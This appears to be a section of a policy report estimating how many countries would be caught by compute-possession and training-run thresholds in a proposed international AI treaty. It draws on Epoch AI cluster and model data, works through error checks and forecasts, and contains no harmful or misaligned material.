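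### A ranking that counted planned sites

TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* is a widely repeated ranking of countries by AI computing power. It lists the United States at 39.7 million H100e and the UAE at 23.1 million, and the ten countries in its table add up to about 79 million. The whole world had roughly 15 million in late 2025, which is less than the UAE's figure alone.

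The error is easy to trace because TRG Datacenters names its source, the GPU clusters dataset. The dataset includes campuses that companies have only proposed, marked "Planned", and TRG Datacenters evidently added them to the existing ones. The table compares TRG's totals with the largest planned entries that Epoch AI recorded.

| Country | TRG Datacenters' total (million H100e) | Largest planned entries (million H100e) |
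|---|---|---|
| United States | 39.7 | at least 36 |
| United Arab Emirates | 23.1 | 22.5 |
| Saudi Arabia | 7.2 | 7.1 |
| South Korea | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| France | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| India | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| China | 0.4 | none |

Almost all of the Emirati total comes from two entries: 20 million H100e for the full five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and 2.5 million for Stargate UAE. Stargate UAE is part of that campus, so the ranking counted it twice. The whole South Korean total comes from one proposed data center. Half of the American total comes from a rumored Meta campus that the dataset marks as unlikely.

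The planned entries are also very rough. For the Abu Dhabi campus, Epoch AI multiplied the announced power by the efficiency it expected of chips in 2030, which was 4,000 H100e per megawatt. That is over three times the efficiency of Colossus 2 today.

The mistake would have been serious for a treaty. The ranking puts the United States, the UAE, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, France and India above a threshold of one million H100e, but not China. By the customs estimate, China is above the threshold, and so are at most three of the five countries other than the United States.

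Two quick checks would have caught these errors. An analyst can compare each national figure, and their sum, with an independent estimate of the world total for the same date. This would show that the American and Emirati figures are too high. It would miss South Korea's 5.1 million, which is implausible but smaller than the world total, so the analyst also has to check the status of each large entry and remove any that isn't operating. Where a dataset lists a campus in phases, a later phase may already include the earlier ones, so adding them can count the same capacity twice.

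### Countries that announce what they build

A list that leaves out planned sites is still biased towards countries that publicize their projects. A government that wants investors has reason to announce a data center early and describe it favorably. In April 2025, the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the UAE, were complete. Satellite images from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the Federation of American Scientists found the steelwork only nearing completion in August. Khazna had first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, then moved the first phase to December 2026. An analyst who relied on the original opening date would have credited the UAE with the chips more than a year too soon.

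Chinese companies have reason to say little about their AI clusters, because publicity could draw the attention of American regulators, even to chips that were imported legally. Researchers also withhold some information. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* omits its method for finding Chinese clusters because some Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports were later redacted or replaced with malware.

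News of a large Chinese project may therefore come from leaks. TechNode (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reports that the AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a site in Inner Mongolia. The only sources are unnamed people familiar with the matter. Epoch AI's projection for Horinger implies about half an H100e per chip, so the first 160,000 would come to about 80,000 H100e, as much as Horinger has now. The project belongs in the planned column, like the campus in Abu Dhabi, but outsiders might not hear when the chips are installed.

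Satellite images reduce this bias for the largest sites, because cooling equipment is visible even when a company doesn't disclose the site, but they help less with smaller ones. Epoch AI warns that its list may be missing many data centers below 100 megawatts, and a 100-megawatt site could hold 50,000 to 120,000 H100e, depending on the chips. A confirmed, operating site above the threshold is good evidence that its host state would be inspected. If no such site is listed in a state, that is some evidence that the state has none when the threshold is 500,000 H100e per site, much weaker evidence when it is 50,000, and no evidence when it is 16.

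## How many states each possession threshold catches

The counts of states above each possession threshold are this report's own calculations from Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* dataset, which records the size, country and status of more than 500 clusters. They describe mid-2025 because Epoch AI no longer maintains the dataset. Epoch AI's newer list of AI data centers allows a partial update to December 2026.

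### The tally for mid-2025

The count includes a cluster if Epoch AI marks it as operating, rates its existence as confirmed or likely, and treats it as one cluster in one place. It excludes possible duplicates and the earlier phases of clusters that later grew. Epoch AI creates a new entry whenever an owner substantially upgrades a cluster. For example, xAI's Colossus in Memphis appears once with 100,000 chips and again with 200,000, and the count includes only the second entry.

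The tally involves a few judgment calls. It counts Hong Kong as part of China and Taiwan separately. Because many of the recorded sizes are round numbers, it counts a cluster recorded at exactly the threshold as having reached it. It includes no clusters smaller than about 260 H100e, so its figures for the lowest threshold are minimums.

| Threshold (H100e) | States at or above it | Clusters at or above it | States that would drop out at the next threshold |
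|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | at least 27 | more than 160 | Australia, Brazil, Netherlands, Poland, Russia |
| 1,000 | 22 | about 110 | Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, India, Israel, Italy, Japan, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan, Thailand, United Arab Emirates, United Kingdom |
| 10,000 | 5 | 21 | China, Germany, Norway, Switzerland |
| 100,000 | 1 | 3 | United States |
| 500,000 | 0 | 0 | none |

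The United States has 16 of the 21 clusters above 10,000 H100e and all three above 100,000. The three are Colossus, a Meta cluster, and a cluster in Goodyear, Arizona, that Microsoft appears to own and rent to OpenAI. According to Epoch AI, the evidence for the Goodyear cluster is almost all inference and rumor, but the United States would meet both thresholds without it.

China would be caught at 10,000 H100e, judging by the recorded speed of one of its clusters. The largest Chinese entries, at 20,000 and 30,000 H100e, combine several clusters or may do so. The largest entry that Epoch AI treats as a single cluster is listed at 10,000 H100e, rounded to one significant figure, so its true size could be as low as 9,500. But the dataset also lists its speed as 3 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. That figure is rounded too, so the true speed must be at least 2.5 × 10¹⁹, or about 12,600 H100e.

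### The states near each line

The next table gives each state's largest cluster, the date it opened and the total for all the state's recorded clusters.

| State | Largest cluster (H100e) | Name or owner, and opening date | National total (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 200,000 | Colossus, February 2025 | 850,000 |
| Germany | 23,500 | Jupiter, June 2025 | 24,700 |
| Norway | 16,400 | NexGen Cloud, April 2024 | 20,500 |
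| China | at least 12,600 | Unnamed, October 2024 | 110,000 |
| Switzerland | 10,800 | Alps, September 2024 | 10,800 |
| Finland | 8,000 | Nebius, May 2024 | 11,800 |
| Saudi Arabia | 7,500 | Aramco, January 2025 | 8,400 |
| Japan | 6,100 | ABCI 3.0, January 2025 | 17,300 |
| United Kingdom | 5,400 | Isambard-AI, June 2025 | 7,500 |
| Spain | 4,500 | MareNostrum 5, November 2023 | 4,500 |
| Italy | 4,400 | Leonardo, November 2022 | 7,500 |
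| France | 4,100 | Sesterce, July 2024 | 13,000 |
| India | 4,100 | Yotta, May 2024 | 4,100 |
| Sweden | 4,000 | Unnamed, by January 2025 | 4,500 |
| Denmark | 3,000 | Gefion, October 2024 | 3,000 |
| Israel | 2,000 | Israel-1, November 2024 | 2,000 |
| Canada | 2,000 | Unnamed, by January 2025 | 2,800 |
| United Arab Emirates | 1,300 | Core42, October 2024 | 1,300 |
| Singapore | 1,024 | Sustainable Metal Cloud, May 2024 | 1,024 |
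| Taiwan | 1,024 | Ubilink, November 2024 | 1,600 |
| Thailand | 1,024 | GreenNode, June 2024 | 2,000 |
| South Korea | 1,000 | NHN Cloud, November 2023 | 3,300 |
| Brazil | 640 | Petrobras, November 2022 | 640 |
| Russia | 500 | Yandex, November 2021 | 1,200 |
| Poland | 460 | Helios, June 2024 | 1,100 |
| Australia | 450 | Virga, July 2024 | 450 |
| Netherlands | 440 | Snellius, July 2024 | 860 |

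Switzerland exceeds the 10,000 threshold by less than 10 per cent, and Finland is the first state below it. Four states exceed the 1,000 threshold by no more than 3 per cent, while Brazil, the first state below it, is well short. Only the United States exceeds the 100,000 threshold, with twice that amount at a single site. Germany, which ranks second, has less than a quarter of the threshold amount.

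Some entries in the table rest on uncertain or debatable counts. NexGen Cloud advertised "up to" 16,384 H100s in a single cluster in Norway, but Epoch AI is not fully confident that they are all at the same site. Denmark's Gefion has only 1,528 H100s. The dataset lists it at 3,000 H100e because it uses the owner's reported speed, which evidently assumes sparsity. Either figure puts Denmark above 1,000. The Saudi cluster consists of 19,725 Groq chips designed only for running trained models. A treaty that excluded such chips would reduce Saudi Arabia's total from 7,500 H100e to about 500, below the 1,000 threshold.

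### Where the number of states falls fastest

Raising the threshold from 16 to 1,000 H100e, a factor of about 60, removes only five of the 27 states. A tenfold rise to 10,000 removes 17 of the remaining 22, and another to 100,000 removes four of the remaining five, a slightly larger share but far fewer states. The number of states caught therefore changes most between 1,000 and 10,000.

The states are spread unevenly within that range. A threshold of 4,000 H100e would cover 14 states and a threshold of 5,000 would cover nine, because the largest clusters in Spain, Italy, France, India and Sweden are each between 4,000 and 4,500 H100e. At the bottom of the range, raising the threshold from 1,000 to 1,100 would exclude Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Thailand.

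Raising the threshold from 1,000 to 1,100 would excuse four states from inspection, though a negotiator might consider it a technical adjustment. This is partly because companies buy chips in standard quantities. They tend to choose server counts that are powers of two, so 128 eight-chip servers make a cluster of 1,024 chips and 512 make one of 4,096. The dataset has many clusters of exactly 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 H100s.

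### An update to December 2026

The results for the higher thresholds have changed most since mid-2025. Epoch AI estimates that no data center on its list reached 500,000 H100e until 23 March 2026, when Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, reached 690,000. Meta's Prometheus had reached 490,000 a month earlier. Colossus 2, in Memphis, now has almost 1.5 million.

Malaysia had no operating cluster in the tally for mid-2025. It now has the DayOne Nusajaya site in Johor Bahru, with power for 330,000 to 570,000 H100e. Epoch AI lists a second DayOne site at Kempas. If Nusajaya is in use, Malaysia is above 100,000 H100e on any reasonable assumption and possibly above 500,000.

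China would have a campus above 100,000 H100e in late December, when the next building at Horinger takes that site from 81,000 to 104,000. The United Arab Emirates will probably cross 100,000 too when the first two buildings of Stargate UAE open.

| Threshold (H100e) | Mid-2025 | December 2026 | States added or about to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | at least 27 | at least 28 | Malaysia |
| 1,000 | 22 | at least 23 | Malaysia |
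| 10,000 | 5 | at least 6 | Malaysia; the UAE once Stargate opens |
| 100,000 | 1 | 2 | Malaysia; China and the UAE soon |
| 500,000 | 0 | 1 or 2 | United States; possibly Malaysia |

These newer figures are for whole sites, so the largest networked cluster at Nusajaya or Horinger could be smaller.

The number of sites above the upper thresholds has probably grown much faster than the number of states. The 99 data centers that Epoch AI covers have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power in total, an average of about 159 megawatts. That average is enough for 76,000 H100e with chips as efficient as those in Horinger, or 189,000 with chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2. Dozens of sites therefore probably exceed 100,000 H100e, up from three recorded clusters in mid-2025, and nearly all of them are in the United States.

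The lower rows of the update are surely too low. Epoch AI's data-center list concentrates on very large sites, so it would miss a new national supercomputer with 10,000 chips. The planned entries in the older dataset give an idea of what may have opened since. Eight more states had a likely or confirmed cluster of at least 10,000 H100e due by the end of 2026:

- Finland, 60,000 H100e, due in the second half of 2025
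- the United Arab Emirates, 55,000 in Ajman, due in the third quarter of 2025
- India, two clusters of 16,400 each, due in 2025
- Italy, 15,000, due in 2025
- the United Kingdom, 110,000 in Loughton, due in the fourth quarter of 2026
- France, 100,000 in Valence, due in 2026
- Saudi Arabia, 45,000, due in 2026
- Taiwan, 25,000, due in 2026

If all the planned projects had opened on time, 14 states would now be above 10,000 H100e. Some certainly haven't opened. The Ajman site was still unfinished long after its first deadline, and developers generally announce more than they build. But only a few of these projects would need to open to double the mid-2025 figure of five states. The plans would also add Australia, with 4,100 H100e, and Vietnam, with about 3,000, to the states above 1,000. Both were due in early 2025. South Korea's next national supercomputer, due in 2026 with 8,800 GPUs, would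 bring the country to just under 10,000 H100e.

European public spending could add more states. *Built for Purpose?* (Sieker, 2025) describes the European Union's plan for 19 "AI Factories" for researchers and small companies, each with up to 25,000 H100e. If every factory got half of that and no two were in the same country, 19 of the 27 member states would be above 10,000. Both conditions are generous, but the planned sizes fall almost exactly in the range where the list of inspected states is most sensitive.

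### National totals in place of largest clusters

In the mid-2025 data, applying the thresholds to national totals adds two states at 1,000 H100e, three at 10,000, and one at each of the two highest thresholds.

| Threshold (H100e) | Largest cluster, by host | National total, by host | Largest cluster, by owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | at least 27 | at least 27 | at least 23 |
| 1,000 | 22 | 24 | 19 |
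| 10,000 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 500,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Japan moves furthest. Its largest cluster has 6,100 H100e, but it has nine recorded clusters, which add up to 17,300. France goes from 4,100 to 13,000 with six clusters. Two of those belong to a cloud company, Sesterce, and the evidence for them includes private correspondence with Epoch AI. Without either one of the two, France would fall back to about 8,900. Finland reaches 11,800 by adding a smaller Nebius cluster and LUMI, the public supercomputer that the cloud census of 2023 missed. (LUMI counts as 2,300 H100e here and 4,600 by 16-bit speed, because its AMD chips are no faster at 8 bits.)

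A threshold of 1,000 H100e adds Russia and Poland, which each have three clusters of 300 to 500 H100e. The three Russian clusters belong to the internet company Yandex and date from 2021. The 2023 census recorded no cloud region in Russia, so a list of inspected states based on it would have omitted Russia.

China's national total is about 110,000 H100e, which passes the 100,000 threshold. The margin looks thin only because few Chinese clusters are on record. The customs estimate of about 2 million at the end of 2025 puts China clearly over the threshold.

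Treating the European Union as one party cuts the number of parties above 1,000 from 22 to 16, because seven of the 22 states are members. At 10,000, the count by single cluster stays the same, since Germany is the only member above the threshold. The count by national total falls from eight to six, because Germany, France and Finland become one party. The members' combined total is about 71,000 H100e, which would keep the Union below a threshold of 100,000, at least in the mid-2025 data, but the margin is too small to rely on.

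### Owner states in place of host states

In the count by owner, each company's clusters count toward the state where it is headquartered, and the anonymous Chinese clusters count as Chinese-owned. Several European supercomputers belong wholly or partly to EuroHPC, a joint body of the European Union and participating states. These count toward the host state if a national institution is a co-owner, and toward no single state if EuroHPC is the only owner listed.

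At 10,000 H100e, an owner rule still catches five states, but one of them changes. Norway has more than 20,000 H100e on its soil but would have no inspected hardware, because foreign companies own all three of its clusters. One belongs to NexGen Cloud, a British company, and would count toward the United Kingdom instead. The other two belong to Northern Data, a German company.

At the 1,000 threshold, counting by owner instead of host changes the status of more states. Finland drops out because Nebius is Dutch and EuroHPC owns LUMI, while the Netherlands joins the list because of the Nebius cluster. Israel drops out because Nvidia owns its cluster. Vietnam joins because VNG owns the GreenNode cluster in Bangkok, and Thailand stays on the list because a second cluster has a Thai owner. The dataset names no owner for the main clusters in Canada and Sweden, so neither country is counted. If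 the clusters in both countries had domestic owners, the total would be 21, one fewer than the count by host.

The newest large sites would also count toward different states. DayOne has its headquarters in Singapore, so Singapore could replace Malaysia above 100,000 H100e, or the tenants' home states could if the tenants own the chips. So few states are above that line that the ownership of a single site can determine a large part of the list.

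### Halving and doubling the capacities

The capacities listed for many of these clusters could plausibly be off by a factor of two. Owners advertise chips they may not have installed, and a reported speed can double if it assumes sparsity. A simple test is to recount the states above each threshold with every capacity in the mid-2025 table halved, and then with every capacity doubled.

The number of states caught does not change at thresholds of 16, 100,000 or 500,000 H100e. The smallest of the 27 states above the 16 H100e threshold has 440, so its estimate would have to be almost thirty times too high for it to drop out.

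At a threshold of 1,000, halving the estimates removes the United Arab Emirates, Singapore, Taiwan, Thailand and South Korea, leaving 17 states. Doubling them adds Brazil and, narrowly, Russia, for a total of 24. Most of the list is therefore fairly secure against errors of this size.

A threshold of 10,000 catches between two and nine states, depending on whether every capacity is halved or doubled. If capacities were half as large, only the United States and Germany would remain. China would drop out only because its larger entries don't clearly describe single clusters. Finland, Saudi Arabia, Japan and the United Kingdom would join if capacities were twice as large. This range doesn't account for clusters missing from the dataset.

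For the newer sites, the same test leaves the United States and Malaysia above 100,000 H100e in December 2026, and China passes that threshold early if its capacity is doubled. Malaysia could be on either side of 500,000, because half of the lowest estimate for Nusajaya is 165,000 H100e and twice the highest is 1.14 million.

### Allowing for clusters that nobody recorded

The dataset covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, but Epoch AI considers the overall distribution broadly representative. If it covered the same share of every state's capacity, the actual national totals would be five to ten times those recorded. The number of states with at least 10,000 H100e would then rise from eight to between 19 and 24, and the number with at least 100,000 from two to between four and eight.

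These ranges are only a rough guide, because coverage almost certainly varies by country. Governments publicize their supercomputers, and Epoch AI took many entries from Top500, a public ranking of the world's fastest. Switzerland's recorded total consists of one such machine, so multiplying it by ten would add the equivalent of nine more without evidence that they exist. Commercial clusters are easier to miss. Malaysia's recorded total was zero, so multiplying it can't account for any clusters that were missed.

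The mid-2025 tally of recorded clusters seems to miss most of the AI chips outside the United States and China. The clusters it records there add up to about 156,000 H100e, while the customs shares imply about 3.6 million for the same states at the end of 2025. Even after half a year's growth, the recorded clusters would be less than a tenth of that, and the tally doesn't show who holds the rest.

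Nine recorded clusters of 1,000 H100e or more also have no country listed. One has 8,192 H100s somewhere in "the Nordics". It would put Iceland over the 1,000 threshold if it is there, or lift Sweden's total to about 12,700 and put Sweden over the 10,000 threshold if it is in Sweden.

Because unrecorded clusters can only add states to the list, a dataset with low coverage gives a minimum number of states, provided that the clusters it records are real. A maximum has to come from the world total. By the customs estimate, at most 36 states besides the United States and China could have held 100,000 H100e each at the end of 2025, or at most seven could have held 500,000 each.

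How much weight each line can bear follows from these tests:

At 16 H100e, the states listed are well established, but their number is a minimum. The 2023 cloud census also found AI chips in Indonesia, Ireland, Malaysia, Mexico, South Africa and Turkey, which brings the list to 33 states, not counting Hong Kong. Some of the cloud regions in those six states may have held fewer than 16 H100e, but many governments, universities and companies in other countries can afford a cluster that size, so the true number is probably well above 33.

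At 1,000, about 17 states are firm. Several more are at or near the line, and there are probably others that nobody has recorded.

We can only guess how many states a threshold of 10,000 chips would catch. Records show at least five in mid-2025 and at least six in December 2026, but the scaled-up national totals suggest about 20. Many states could also reach the threshold with a single order of chips.

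A threshold of 100,000 certainly catches the United States, and very likely catches Malaysia if its site is in use. It certainly catches China if it applies to the national total, and is about to catch China if it applies to a single site. How many other states it catches depends on construction schedules that outsiders know only roughly.

At a threshold of 500,000 chips per site, the United States is the only state that clearly qualifies. Sites that large are hard to hide, so an unexpected state is less likely to qualify here than at any other threshold. The open question is what chips are in Johor Bahru, Malaysia.

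## How many states each training-run threshold catches

A country can have enough chips for a large training run without anyone there having carried one out. The public records of such runs are lists of models. The main one, Epoch AI's database, assigns each model to the country of the organization that developed it. Stanford HAI explains that one author at an institution in a country is enough for a model to count for that country, so a joint project can count for several. The location of the chips doesn't affect the assignment, so this is a count by user state.

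### Countries whose developers have crossed each line

| Threshold (FLOP) | Countries with a developer above it | Evidence up to |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | at least 18 | April 2024 |
| 10²⁴ | at least 7: China, France, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, United Arab Emirates, United Kingdom, United States | December 2025 |
| 10²⁵ | 5: China, France, Saudi Arabia, United Kingdom, United States | mid-2025 |
| 10²⁶ | 1: United States | mid-2025 |

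The 10²³ figure comes from *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024), which searched benchmark rankings, model repositories and news in 15 languages besides English. It found 81 models from 18 countries: 43 from the United States, 19 from China, six from the United Kingdom, three from multinational teams and ten from other countries. The last ten can represent at most ten countries, so at least five of the 18 took part only in a multinational project. A treaty would have to specify whether such participation is enough to make a state inspectable. The count of 18 is also well out of date. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) estimates that at least 324 models had probably passed 10²³ by May 2025, four times as many as a year earlier.

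No count by country exists for the draft treaty's approval threshold of 10²² FLOP, but Rahman and colleagues put the number of models above it in the hundreds by early 2024.

At 10²⁴, the United Arab Emirates qualifies through Falcon-180B, a model from an Abu Dhabi research institute that took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. South Korea qualifies through A.X K1, which SK Telecom (2025) unveiled in December 2025 as part of a government program for domestic AI models. Its total can be estimated with the usual rule of thumb for language models:

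*training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens*

A.X K1 has 519 billion parameters but uses only 33 billion of them on any one token (a short piece of text that the model learns from), and only those 33 billion count toward its training compute. With about 10 trillion tokens, that gives 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An analyst who mistakenly used all 519 billion would get 3 × 10²⁵ and add South Korea to the list of states caught by the next higher threshold.

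By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that met the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Twenty came from American developers, six from Google DeepMind, four from China, two from the French company Mistral and one from Saudi Aramco. The United Kingdom is on the list only because Google DeepMind, which works in both the United Kingdom and the United States, has its headquarters in London. It would drop off if models were assigned to states by ownership, because Google DeepMind belongs to an American company.

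Saudi Arabia's inclusion is even less certain. *Compute-intensive models*, an Epoch AI table whose newest entries date from February 2025, puts Aramco's model at 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 5 per cent above the line. The estimate multiplies 250 billion parameters by "seven trillion data points", a phrase from a trade news report, and assumes that a data point is a token. If it isn't, the training run could have been far smaller. The largest Saudi cluster in the mid-2025 tally (excluding Groq chips, which can't train models) had about 500 H100e and would have needed some 20 months for a 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP run. Aramco may have used an unrecorded cluster or rented one abroad, but the simplest explanation is that the estimate is too high.

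### States with enough chips

The second list comes from the tally of clusters by state. It includes a state if its largest recorded cluster could finish a run of the given size in 90 days at 40 per cent utilization. It excludes the Saudi Groq chips, so Saudi Arabia drops off the list at 10²⁵.

| Threshold (FLOP) | H100e needed | States with a large enough cluster, mid-2025 | December 2026 | Developers' countries on record |
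|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 32 | at least 27 | at least 28 | at least 18 |
| 10²⁴ | 325 | at least 27 | at least 28 | at least 7 |
| 10²⁵ | 3,250 | 13 | at least 14 | 5 |
| 10²⁶ | 32,500 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The three states in the last row are the United States, China and, if the Johor Bahru site is in use, Malaysia.

The gap is easiest to examine at 10²⁵, because the states on each list are known. Nine states had the hardware in mid-2025 but no recorded developer: Finland, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Norway, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. In several of them, the hardware is a public supercomputer. Germany's Jupiter and Switzerland's Alps serve many research groups, and giving the whole machine to one team for three months would shut out the rest. If a team could use only a quarter of a cluster, the cluster would need 13,000 H100e. Only the United States, Germany and Norway would clearly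 qualify, and China would be borderline. In Norway, the chips belong to foreign cloud companies whose customers may be anywhere.

Most of the world's AI chips are used for something other than large training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers combined. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta together probably used less than half.

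The capacity list also depends heavily on how long a run can last. Recent leading runs took around 100 days, and Epoch AI considers nine months a rough upper limit. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 1,080 H100e if it lasts nine months, and 17 states had a single cluster that large. If it lasts 30 days, it needs 9,700, and five states had a large enough cluster. Longer runs need fewer chips but delay the model, so they seem more plausible for a government that wants a national model than for a company racing its competitors.

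The first list includes some states because of models that their developers trained in another country. *Compute-intensive models* records 57,000 of Google's TPU v4 chips for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google DeepMind released in December 2023. At their rated speed, those chips are equivalent to about 16,000 H100e, three times the largest British cluster in the tally, which opened 18 months after the model's release. Google very probably trained the model mostly or entirely outside the United Kingdom. A treaty that assigned each training run to the state where it took place would probably leave the United Kingdom off the 10²⁵ list, though its own chips would put it on the list of states that could do such a run.

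Malaysia may have enough chips for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which would be larger than any known run by a French or British developer. But none of the 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP came from a Malaysian developer.

### How wrong the estimates can be

Few developers publish a FLOP figure, so outsiders usually estimate it. The best estimates use either the rule of thumb above or the number of chips and the length of the run. When a developer discloses none of the figures these methods need, Epoch AI compares the model's test scores with those of models whose training compute is known.

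Epoch AI labels its training-compute estimates by reliability, and expects "confident" ones to be within a factor of 3 of the truth, "likely" ones within 10 and "speculative" ones within 30. The thresholds are only a factor of 10 apart, so a "likely" estimate can place a model one threshold too high or too low. Even for GPT-4, one of the most studied models, the 90 per cent interval runs from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which includes the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

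Epoch AI tested the score-based method on models whose training compute was known, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method wrongly put the Chinese model Qwen2.5-72B above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, estimating 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP when training took 7.9 × 10²⁴. This error wouldn't have changed the list of states, because China had other models above the threshold, but a similar error could have changed it for a country with only one model.

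Of the five countries on the 10²⁵ list, only the United States is certain to belong there. China is nearly certain, since it would drop off only if four separate estimates were all too high. France's place depends on two estimates for Mistral, and the higher one is 2.1 × 10²⁵ and rated "likely". The list could also be missing countries, because Epoch AI found another 22 models that are probably below the threshold but could be above it.

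Public information about training runs is getting worse. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, training data size or training time for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Eight of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list have no compute figure. Epoch AI included them because they perform well and their developers had enough chips.

It seems likely that someone has trained a model with well over 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP without giving outsiders enough information to estimate the compute used. In September 2026, Epoch AI's summary of its findings still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run. According to the same summary, training compute for leading language models grows about fivefold a year. Grok-3, released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest run had grown at the fivefold rate since then,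 it would have reached about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026. The Colossus 2 site in Memphis could perform 4.5 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days if it did nothing else, so the hardware for a run much larger than Grok 4's exists. Growth may have slowed, though, and the summary may be out of date, since it names a data center smaller than Colossus 2 as the largest.

China's absence above 10²⁶ FLOP is the entry that should most concern a negotiator. The Horinger campus alone could complete a run of 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, and Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. Stanford HAI estimates that American models use more compute than Chinese ones, but says the recent figures can't be fully substantiated because American developers don't report theirs. The gap between the two countries at this threshold is therefore based on estimates for both.

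### What counts toward a model's total

Developers now do much of their work on a model after the first long training stage, for instance by giving it practice problems and rewarding correct answers. They often start from a model that somebody else trained. The total training compute then depends on whether the compute used to train the original model counts.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, shows how uncertain compute estimates can make it hard to tell which thresholds a training run crosses. Scher and colleagues estimate that it took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is four times the limit in their proposed ban and less than half the EU's threshold. If that estimate is off by up to a factor of 3 in either direction, the true figure is between 1.3 × 10²⁴ and 1.2 × 10²⁵. R1 would exceed the ban's limit anywhere in that range, but it would exceed the EU's threshold only near the top.

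DeepSeek built R1 by training its earlier model V3 further, and Epoch AI counts the two as one model. If the later stage used a tenth of the total compute, or 4 × 10²³ FLOP, R1 would fall below the 10²⁴ ban under a treaty that counted only new training. It would still exceed the draft's 10²³ limit on further training if V3 was older than the agreement.

Counting inherited compute can change which countries a threshold catches, as well as which models. AI Singapore, a national research program, took Meta's Llama 3.1-70B and trained it further on Southeast Asian languages. *Compute-intensive models* lists the result at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but Meta's original training accounts for 99 per cent of that. The added training came to about 8 × 10²² FLOP, most of it from 128 chips running for three weeks. Including the inherited compute puts Singapore over a 10²⁴ threshold and close to 10²⁵. Without it,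 Singapore's model falls below 10²³, though it is still above the level at which the draft treaty would require approval.

If inherited compute counts, anyone with a single chip and a downloaded model could put their country above 10²⁴ FLOP. The same table lists an Nvidia version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama at 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, although Nvidia's own training used only about 10²⁰, or four days on one H100. Counting only new training avoids this problem but lets a developer split one large run into stages and call each a separate model. The draft's lower limit for further training is an attempt at a compromise, and some rule like it looks unavoidable.

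An agreement would also have to define whether the computing used for failed experiments and for generating synthetic training data counts toward the threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, don't class either use as training.

### Forecasts of the number of models

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will exceed each threshold. They project the world's total AI computing, which grows about fourfold a year in their median case. They assign 40 per cent of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent after that, then divide this training share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their medians, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets, next to the number of models Epoch AI had identified by mid-2025.

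| | Above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified by mid-2025 | 33 | 2 | 0 |
| Forecast for end of 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| Forecast for end of 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| Forecast for end of 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

Epoch AI published a forecast a month later, starting from the size of the largest run. It expected about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 depending on investment, and more than 200 by 2030. Both forecasts extrapolate from the same Epoch AI database, so the closeness of 24 and 30 is weaker evidence of accuracy than it would be if they used independent data.

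The forecast for the 10²⁵ threshold has held up so far. Kumar and Manning forecast 23 models at the end of 2024 and 45 a year later, so the actual count of 33 at the halfway point is about what they predicted. Their method also reproduces the counts for 2020 to 2023 within its intervals, but this is an easy test because they fitted it to data from those years.

The forecast for 10²⁶ is much harder to check. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues calculated that the largest models would pass that line within the year if the trend continued. The first on record, Grok-3, came two months late. Kumar and Manning counted two models above the line in April 2025. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list also has two models with estimates above it, but one is Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May, so at least one earlier estimate must have changed. So few figures are published that even if the world has 24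 such models by the end of 2026, as forecast, the public record might confirm only a handful.

None of these forecasts covers how many *states* will pass a threshold, and the number of models is a poor guide to that because a new model above a threshold usually comes from a company that has already crossed it. The 33 models above 10²⁵ came from 12 developers in five countries. Poleg, in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of the estimated training compute in Epoch AI's notable-model data up to August 2026. That is consistent with few countries being above the highest thresholds, but shares of compute don't show which countries are above a lower one. South Korea's A.X K1 used less than half a per cent of the compute that Grok-3 did, yet that is twice the threshold for the draft treaty's ban.

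### Joining and leaving the list

At the end of 2023, four models were above 10²⁵, all from American developers or Google DeepMind. By Epoch AI's estimates, three more states joined the list in under seven weeks in early 2024: China with Zhipu's GLM-4, announced on 17 January; France with Mistral Large, announced on 26 February; and Saudi Arabia with Aramco's model, presented on 4 March. Over the next year or so, the number of models above the line roughly tripled, but no other state joined.

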